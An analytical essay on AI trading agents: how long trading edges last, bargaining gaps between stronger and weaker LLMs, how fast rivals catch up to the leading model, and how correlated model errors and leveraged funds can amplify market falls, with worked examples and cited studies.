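Published strategies still earn something, at least on paper. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists three common explanations: the returns are payment for risk, trading costs use them up, or practical obstacles stop investors from competing them away. If the returns are payment for risk, they are not an edge. A real edge can last only if something stops rivals from using it but doesn't stop its owner.

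High trading costs can help an edge last. McLean and Pontiff found that strategies kept more of their return when they relied on shares that are expensive or risky to trade, and the GPT-4 drift was also strongest in small companies. But high costs protect only a trader who pays less than everyone else. At 0.05% for each purchase and sale, the GPT-4 portfolio would still have more than quadrupled its money over the sample, but at 0.2% it would have made no profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that market makers are the most likely to benefit because they trade very cheaply. Most other investors can expect little. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) estimates an average expected return of 0.04% a month across 204 strategies, after accounting for bid-ask spreads, publication and modern trading technology.

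Rivals cannot easily copy an edge that comes from private data, because they lack the evidence behind it. Systematically Biased describes the standard example, satellite pictures of the car parks at large shops. An investor who counts the cars can estimate sales before the company reports them. This edge should last while few others have the pictures, however good their models are. An edge from reading public documents more carefully is much easier for rivals to match. Kirtac found that LLaMA-3's advantage over simpler methods was largest in articles with complicated wording, and any rival with an equally good model can read those too.

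Some mispricings also last because their cause keeps returning. Index funds have to buy a share when it joins their index, and many investors sell losing shares at the end of the year to reduce their taxes. Meng and Chen expect such patterns to outlive those that come from correctable mistakes. That seems right, but rivals can still split the profit each time a pattern recurs.

Of the things that protect a trading edge, AI seems most likely to weaken small capacity. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can take before its own price impact uses up the gain. In the n-trader example, making price impact ten times larger cuts the number of traders who can cover a research cost of 1 from nine to two. Suppose a pattern in a few tiny companies can earn at most $200,000 a year. A fund whose research team costs $1 million has no reason to look for it. But if an AI agent can find and test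 the pattern for $20,000, several firms will have reason to look for it at once, and opportunities that were too small to attract competition will start to attract it.

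## Can a better model keep its lead over weaker rivals?

Some advantages come from being ahead of rivals rather than from knowing something they will never find out. A trader whose model processes news slightly sooner or better than everyone else's can profit even if all the traders follow the same strategy. The value of the lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up and how much the leader must spend to stay ahead. The best records of both come from high-frequency trading, in which computers send orders within thousandths or millionths of a second.

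### Speed races

Two heavily traded products, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York, follow the S&P 500 index. Their prices move together over minutes, but within a millisecond one may move before the other. A fast trader who sees the futures price rise can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price follows. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. But the profit from a gap stayed constant, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed.

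The reason is that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker offers the fund at 100.00, and then a jump in the futures price makes it worth 100.05. Nine fast traders try to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. All ten saw the same public price at the same moment. If they are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, and in the other nine the market maker loses 5 cents a share. Doubling everyone's speed halves the time the price gap stays open, but the gap is still 5 cents and one order still arrives first.

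More rivals or faster ones change who gets the prize without shrinking it, unlike in the n-trader example. New prizes also keep appearing because prices keep moving. But a trader who doesn't get faster loses their edge. A reaction time of 50 milliseconds was fast enough for more than half of the price gaps in 2005, but by 2011 more than half closed within 7 milliseconds.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Traders would gain nothing by arriving first within that tenth of a second, so the nine traders would have to outbid each other instead, and the price would rise towards 100.05, something like in the n-trader example.

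Ordinary market data show only the winners of a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) also identifies the losers, because it uses the messages that trading firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses, so the losers were mostly firms that won other races.

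The average race was worth only half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move. But together the races cost about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Market makers pass their losses on by quoting worse prices, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading at those prices by 17%. They estimate that races in shares are worth around $5 billion a year worldwide, though this extrapolates a long way from one exchange. The firms' profit is smaller because they have to pay for speed.

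AI models fit this precedent only partly, because a faster order always beats a slower one, while a better model is merely right more often. The closest match is probably trading on news, where several models may read the same headline correctly and the first to act gets the best price.

### Why both firms pay for a better model

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10. Each can spend 3 on a better model, which wins the whole prize against a rival without one. If both firms buy the model, or neither does, they split the prize. Each firm's profit is as follows.

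| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not invest | 5 | 0 |
| Firm invests | 7 | 2 |

Investing earns a firm 7 instead of 5 if its rival doesn't invest, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival does. Each firm therefore does better by investing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 5 if neither had invested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a two-firm version of Meng and Chen's investment race. Firms that meet repeatedly might learn to hold back, but in a single round neither has a reason to.

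One important assumption is the cost of the better model. Whether or not its rival invests, a firm gains half the prize, or 5, by investing, so neither firm will buy a model that costs more than 5. The most wasteful case is a cost just under 5, where both firms invest and keep almost nothing.

The other assumption is that the better model takes the whole prize. If it takes only a share p, investing gains a firm 10(p − ½) in either column, which exceeds the cost of 3 only if p is above 80%. With a share of 70%, neither firm would invest, and each would keep its 5. So the dilemma is severe where a small lead decides the whole outcome, as in a speed race, and it can disappear where the weaker side still gets a decent share.

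The example also treats the spending as pure waste. That is nearly true of saving a few microseconds, which makes the same price correction happen imperceptibly sooner. But a better model might find mispricings that nobody had noticed, and the investment would then increase the total prize as well as change who wins it.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Bargaining experiments give the clearest figures on how much the stronger model takes, because researchers can give the same deal to different pairs of models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and each pair had at most 30 rounds to agree.

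The table compares DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, with three weaker models in the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal. Discounts are relative to the retail price.

| DeepSeek-R1's opponent | Discount the opponent gets as buyer | Discount the opponent gives as seller |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
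| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |

A weak model costs a seller much more than it costs a buyer. The weak buyers paid up to about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, while the weak sellers received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case. The sellers' percentages measure the fall in price, and the percentage fall in profit is larger. A shop that buys at 80 and normally sells at 100 loses nearly half its profit if the price falls by 9.5%.

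Some of these losses came from blunders rather than from being outbargained. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget at a rate of almost 12%, compared with under 3% for the strongest models. Several buyers revealed a generous budget early on and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. An edge that comes from exploiting such mistakes should shrink once even cheap models stop making them. The gap between the models was also wide, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. Getting the best prices wasn't enough to earn the most, either. Although o3 did so in both roles, it closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller.

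Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models of the same generation on real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models sell their belongings and buy things on their behalf, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had the large model Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the trades from one of the all-Opus runs were actually carried out.

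For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so some of Opus's advantage may come from spotting better opportunities. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has some interest in the result.

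The people with the weaker model apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. A trading firm would notice sooner because it sees its profits every day, but it still might not know whether poor results came from its model or from bad luck.

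A shift of about $2.50 is also much less than the whole prize. If the seller would accept as little as $15 and the buyer would pay up to $25, the shift changes an even split of the $10 difference to 75% and 25%. That gain would be too small to justify spending 3 in the example above. But someone who rents a better model for a few cents per deal needs only a tiny advantage to come out ahead, so the pressure to upgrade is likely to be strong wherever upgrading is cheap.

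### How long a model stays ahead

Leads among the top public models are now very short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one capabilities index, scored it at 174, five points above the previous record. By 17 November, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported Epoch's tests of six models on its own office tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level on the index. That is a lead of about a week. (None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.)

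The top models' scores were just as close a month earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at 169 and Google's at 166. Such small gaps may not mean much. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model is often about 10 points wide, and Lee's earlier Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 instead of 169. It also found that Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so the leader depends on the task.

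For firms that only rent their models, even these leads hardly matter, because a rival can rent the same model on the day it comes out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than the lag on any single date. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

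The lag also varies by field. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in October. Nobody seems to have measured it for trading, where Barton and colleagues' results suggest that a better model may not help much.

In the investment dilemma, fast catching up can reduce firms' incentive to invest as well as the leader's advantage. Suppose the prize is 10 a year, and a firm that doesn't invest can match its rival for free after m months by downloading an open model. The better model then earns its owner an extra 5m/12, which is about 1.7 for a four-month lead. That doesn't cover a cost of 3, so neither firm should invest. Investing would be worthwhile only if the lead lasted more than seven months or the prize were nearly twice as large.

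### Models that nobody else can use

All these figures are measured from a model's public release, and a company could keep its lead longer by not releasing its best model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They certainly use some models before the public can. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2 without its safeguards, to vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). That restriction probably matters less for trading, since the safeguards mainly concern misuse.

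Delaying releases increases a laboratory's lead over its customers more than its lead over other laboratories. Suppose laboratory A is one month ahead of laboratory B, and both wait six months before each release. A is still one month ahead of B, but firms that rent the best public model are now six months behind A, and users of open models are ten months behind at the current lag. If A traded with its unreleased model, or licensed it to a single fund, A or the fund would have a lead over most of the market that would not appear in public rankings.

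A laboratory that keeps a model to itself gives up the revenue from selling access, and it may not earn as much by trading, because trading strategies can absorb only so much money. Delaying release by a few months would cost less than never releasing the model and might capture much of the benefit. No laboratory is publicly known to have done this, though one that did would probably keep it secret.

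## Why do separately built AI agents make the same choices?

Firms that rent the same model can expect their agents to behave alike, but agents built on different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. As in the n-trader example, shared mistakes move prices further from fundamental value than unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel out.

### Copying, shared information and similar models

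Suppose ten trading agents sell the same share within a minute. Two may have sold for their own reasons, and the other eight copied them because they took the sales as a sign of bad news. All ten may have read the same profit warning. Or they may have read an ambiguous report, and their models all tend to treat vague wording as bad news. The trading record looks much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the agents' trades from each other would stop the copying but wouldn't correct a shared tendency to misread reports.

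Economists call copying herding, and it can be sensible for each person who does it. In an example from Wang (2026), *AI in Information Cascades*, analysts decide one after another whether to recommend a share. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier analysts recommended. The share is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, so one good signal raises the chance that it is good to 70%, and a second raises it to 84.5%. If the third analyst's signal is bad, the chance falls back only to 70%, so that analyst still recommends the share. Every later analyst is in the same position and recommends it too, whatever their own signal. If the share is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals are both wrong and start such a run.

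According to Wang, when many analysts rely on the same AI signal, runs of identical recommendations become more likely, but each run is weaker evidence. If the first two analysts had only repeated one model's forecast, their agreement would count as a single signal, and a third analyst with a bad signal would be back at even odds. But the third analyst can make that correction only if they know where the others got their opinion.

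### How many independent agents is a group worth?

A formula from survey statistics measures how much accuracy a group loses when its members make similar errors. Suppose N agents each estimate a share's value. Each error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

- The variance of the sum of the errors is Nσ² for the agents' own variances, plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents.
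- Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N². The variance of the average is therefore σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.
- The average of M fully independent agents would have variance σ²/M. The two variances are equal when M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This M is the effective number of independent agents.

| Agents | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
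| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.70, averaging a thousand agents is barely more accurate than averaging ten. The variance of the average can also be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N, and adding agents shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from error that all the agents share, which averaging does not reduce. If each agent is typically off by 10, the average of a thousand independent agents is typically off by 0.3. With a correlation of 0.70, it is typically off by 8.4, however many more agents are added.

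The effective number measures how much the agents add to each other, not how good each one is. Ten copies of an excellent forecaster may count as one agent and still do better than ten independent mediocre ones.

### Forty copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula with agents that bet on the answers to questions. Most of the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. An automated market maker quoted a price for each answer and raised the price of whichever one the agents bought, so the final prices showed which answer the group favored.

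The agents traded in random order, three times per question. Each started with $100 and kept its gains and losses over 50 questions. An agent bet only if its stated confidence in an answer was higher than the answer's price, and it bet more when the gap was larger. For example, an agent with 90% confidence in an answer priced at 60 cents spent 30% of its money on that answer.

| Agents | Accuracy (95% interval) | Effective number |
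|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% ± 1.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% ± 4.0 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% ± 2.8 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% ± 5.8 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% ± 1.5 | 1.48 |

The data show that the ten-agent market gained very little from having ten agents. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, far above anything in the table. Begin and colleagues conclude that the market fails to match a single agent, but the data don't establish that because the intervals overlap.

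The paper's main figure for the correlation between honest agents in a market, 0.70, comes from markets that also contained one to nine saboteurs, agents instructed to bet against the truth. In markets without saboteurs, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68, which makes ten agents worth about 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.70.

Imitating each other added little to the agents' similarity, even though they could see the price, which reflected earlier bets. Copies of Llama that answered alone, with no market, still had correlations of 0.59 and 0.65 in two tests. Most of the similarity must therefore come from the model and the questions.

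Begin and colleagues ran the same test without a market on four small models from different developers. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Pairs of different models averaged 0.40. At these averages, ten copies of one model would count as 1.4 independent agents, and a mixed group of ten would count as more, but still only 2.2.

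### What preference training changes

Developers usually train an LLM in stages. The model learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and then goes through preference training, which adjusts it to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. Begin and colleagues suspected that this last stage makes agents more alike, so they compared three models just before and just after it.

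| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu comparisons are more convincing than Princeton's. Princeton's model was close to guessing before preference training, and guesses are uncorrelated, so almost any training that made its choices more consistent would have raised the correlation. The 70B result also suggests that the effect isn't limited to the smallest models.

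However, all of these correlations are between copies of one model. Copies disagree only because an LLM picks its words partly at random. If a model chooses a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, its copies will often disagree, but if it chooses that answer 99% of the time, they almost never will. Preference training seems to make a model choose the same answer more consistently. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, has the same effect. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.54 to 0.85. So the experiment supports the claim that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but it doesn't show that the training makes Llama more like Qwen. Testing that would require measuring the correlation between different models before and after the training.

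Begin and colleagues also tried to make the agents less alike. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Running them at different temperatures cut it to 0.45. Neither changed accuracy by more than the margin of error. A mix of Llama and Qwen had the lowest correlation, 0.40, but at that level ten agents are still equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

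All the correlations are probably inflated because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions that are common in human writing. Models trained on the same writing will tend to repeat the same misconceptions, but they might agree less when predicting a company's next earnings. It is therefore important to test other questions and larger models.

### Mistakes shared across companies

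Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models would not count as similar just because both knew the material.

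On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 60% for two average models. The same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added nearly 8. If the pattern continues, better models will be more alike even when different companies build them.

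Some models from different companies may also not be entirely separate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

One problem with this measure is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Careful readers who get a question wrong will usually pick the most plausible wrong option, so they will often agree. The official answer can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which appears to be the source of Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Seven questions are too few to explain the overall result, but faulty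 official answers account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves, so they could exaggerate the link between accuracy and similarity.

Newer models also make correlated errors. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine LLMs from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues found nearly the same correlation across small models on questions about misconceptions, which suggests that their result wasn't due to the models' size or the unusual questions. Kohli's other tests gave equivalents of between 1.9 and 2.5 independent models.

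A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the vote would have reached about 94% if the models had the same individual error patterns but were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent models. Using models from different developers didn't help much either, since each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

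Hard questions alone could produce this pattern, because everyone does worse on them. Kohli compared items of similar difficulty and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer grouping. But Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and what is hard for people may differ from what is hard for LLMs.

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the LLM panels. This probably favors the people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If most people misjudged an item, Kohli's method marked them correct and any LLM that disagreed wrong.

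An average correlation can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of queries, while a statistical model with a single shared factor predicted 2.3%. The formula for the effective number describes typical errors, so it may miss a few cases where every model fails.

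### Why different models can still fail together

Reducing correlation also prevents fewer joint errors than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p, both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

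Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A firm that picks a less accurate model for variety could therefore end up with more joint failures.

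### Agents that follow their own signals

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 herding experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with LLM agents in place of 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each informed trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade. Before seeing the signal, the trader states a choice for each possible signal, which shows whether the signal affects their decision.

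In the first version, everyone knows there is news about the asset. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, there is news only 15% of the time, and only the informed traders know whether there is any. The market maker therefore adjusts the price too cautiously, and traders can sometimes profit by following the crowd.

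The agents followed their own signal 61% of the time in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The agents made the same trade regardless of their signal 9% and 0% of the time, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. When the agents did this, they always traded against the crowd.

The averages cover four models that behaved quite differently from one another in the first version. Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%, less often than the professionals did, according to Hansen and Lee (2026), an update of the paper.

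Ignoring the crowd was also often a mistake. In one case the price was 62, and earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and declined to trade once. An informed trader should have valued the asset at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the trading history, calculated values of 70 and 30, and chose to sell after a bad signal. When Hansen and Lee gave the agents extra guidance on making the best decisions, the agents went from ignoring their signal in 0% of choices to ignoring it in 59%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Firms that want profitable agents will probably give similar guidance, so the low rate of herding may not last.

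Even without herding, such agents can act alike if they receive the same signal. The experiment gave each agent its own signal, so their mistakes were unrelated. Ten agents that follow one shared signal are all right or all wrong, so they effectively act as one agent. If they behaved as they did in the second version, at least 97% would trade in the same direction. The professionals would split more, since about one in six chose not to trade regardless of the signal. The agents' tendency to trust their own information reduces copying but makes them respond more uniformly to anything they all read, and much of what trading agents read is public.

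The LLMs also seemed to share the human habit of associating green with good news and red with bad news. They followed the signal 99% of the time when the colors had those meanings, but only 51% of the time when Hansen and Lee swapped them. After the swap, the agents traded the wrong way on both signals in 25% of decisions. Every agent had been told correctly what the colors meant, so copying and false information can't explain these errors. They probably came from an association that the models learned from human writing.

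The best evidence from a real market concerns people who consult the same model. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading during each outage with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, so some apparently relied on ChatGPT. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages.

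If investors had mainly been copying each other's trades, losing ChatGPT should have made little difference. The results fit He's explanation that ChatGPT gives many investors similar readings of the news, although He could not see what anyone asked or which investors used it. The sample is also small, with only 21 outages. Some users may have switched to another chatbot, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

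Copying and shared models can also reinforce each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a shared AI model creates a risk that adding agents cannot dilute, much like the ρσ² term above. If agents also defer to each other more under stress, their choices become correlated even when no shared shock hits them. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so the paper shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

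## When do similar agents steady a market, and when do they break it?

Similar agents can help a market. If a share is worth 120 and trades at 100, a hundred agents that all see the gap will close it faster than a hundred that disagree about it. But agents that buy together may also sell together, and then the price can fall far below what the share is worth. Two such falls happened in computer-driven trading years before anyone traded with LLMs. In August 2007, funds with similar portfolios sold the same shares in the same week. In May 2010, programs that held only small positions reacted to one another within seconds.

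### August 2007: similar funds sell together

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost heavily. The press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far. The funds used statistical models to buy some shares and sell short an equal value of others, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have left them roughly unaffected. The market was calm when the heavy losses began, and the S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August.

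Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see what the funds held, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the US shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. In the right-hand column below, the bought and shorted positions together total eight times the fund's capital, which Khandani and Lo considered realistic for the time.

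| Date | Return without borrowing | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In their explanation, a large fund or bank trading desk had probably lost money on investments tied to US mortgages, needed cash, and quickly closed out its share portfolio. Its trades pushed down the prices of shares it had bought and pushed up the prices of those it had shorted. Other funds held much the same positions, so they lost money too. Many of them then cut their positions, by choice or because they had breached their lenders' limits, and those trades moved the same prices further. Closing positions because losses have breached a debt or risk limit is called forced unwinding.

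The rebound on 10 August is the best evidence for this account. A rush to sell moves prices only until it ends, while bad news about the companies would have changed their prices for longer. In the leveraged simulation, a fund that kept its positions all week lost 1.7%. A fund that halved them on Thursday evening would have lost about 27% in three days and regained only 12 percentage points on Friday.

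The funds could end up with the same shares without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out that funds searching the same historical data tend to find the same patterns, and that many also used risk software from the same few vendors. This led to crowding, in which many participants hold the same positions or use the same strategy at once. Most of the funds don't seem to have known how crowded their strategies were.

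Competition had also made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money chased the same gains and markets changed. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 instead of 2:1. So a shrinking edge can create danger if traders borrow more to make up for it. Khandani and Lo calculated this leverage from the strategy's returns and did not observe what funds borrowed. But the events of August 1998 are consistent with this explanation. Russia defaulted on its debt that month and several bond-trading funds suffered huge losses, yet the same simulated strategy showed little sign of trouble. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because share-trading funds then had less money and less debt, and fewer firms traded both bonds and shares.

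In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) studied the question using records of individual trades. Their simulations suggest that the unwinding began in July. They identify a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, also seem to have committed less money from 8 August, so the market was least able to absorb sales when the losses were worst.

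Both papers present their explanation as tentative because the funds' records were secret. It still accounts well for losses that hit one type of fund in a calm market and then largely reversed. Who sold first and how much debt was involved are much less certain.

### How ten funds turn a 2% fall into a 3.3% fall

An example shows how the unwinding causes more unwinding. Ten funds each hold 100 of the same asset, bought with 20 of their own money and 80 of debt. Their assets are five times their equity, the most their lenders allow. Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%. Then an outside event lowers the price by 2%.

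- Each fund loses 2, which leaves it with assets of 98 and equity of 18. Five times 18 is 90, so it has to sell 8.
- Together the ten funds sell 80, which lowers the price by another 0.8%.
- That costs each fund another 0.8. It has to sell four times as much as it loses, or 3.2, so the ten funds sell 32 and the price falls by another 0.32%.
- Every round is 0.4 times as large as the one before. The total fall is 2%/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3%.

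For n funds with assets A, leverage L and a price impact of k per unit sold, each round's price fall is n(L − 1)Ak times the previous one. The total fall is the original shock divided by 1 − n(L − 1)Ak.

| Funds | Leverage | Price fall per unit sold | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.01% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 (no debt) | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.01% | 3.3% |
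| 10 | 5 | 0.02% | 10.0% |
| 25 | 5 | 0.01% | Does not settle |

With 25 funds, every round of selling is as large as the last, so the price keeps falling. This result assumes, for simplicity, that each fund's losses are always calculated on holdings of 100. Real holdings shrink as funds sell, so later rounds are smaller. If we allow for this, the 2% shock becomes a fall of 3.2% with ten funds and about 10% with 25. By then, each of the 25 has sold a third of its assets and lost two-fifths of its equity.

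Similarity matters here because n counts only the funds that hold the same asset. If the ten funds each held a different asset, and every asset had the same 2% shock, each price would fall by only 2.1%. Yet the funds would start with the same debt and equity as when they all held one asset. A fund can't tell from its own accounts which case it is in, because the cases differ only in what the other funds own.

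The example has no outside buyers. In a real market, outsiders usually buy when the price has fallen too far, as probably happened on 10 August 2007. The spiral is dangerous when forced sales arrive faster than those buyers do.

### The Flash Crash: programs that hold almost nothing

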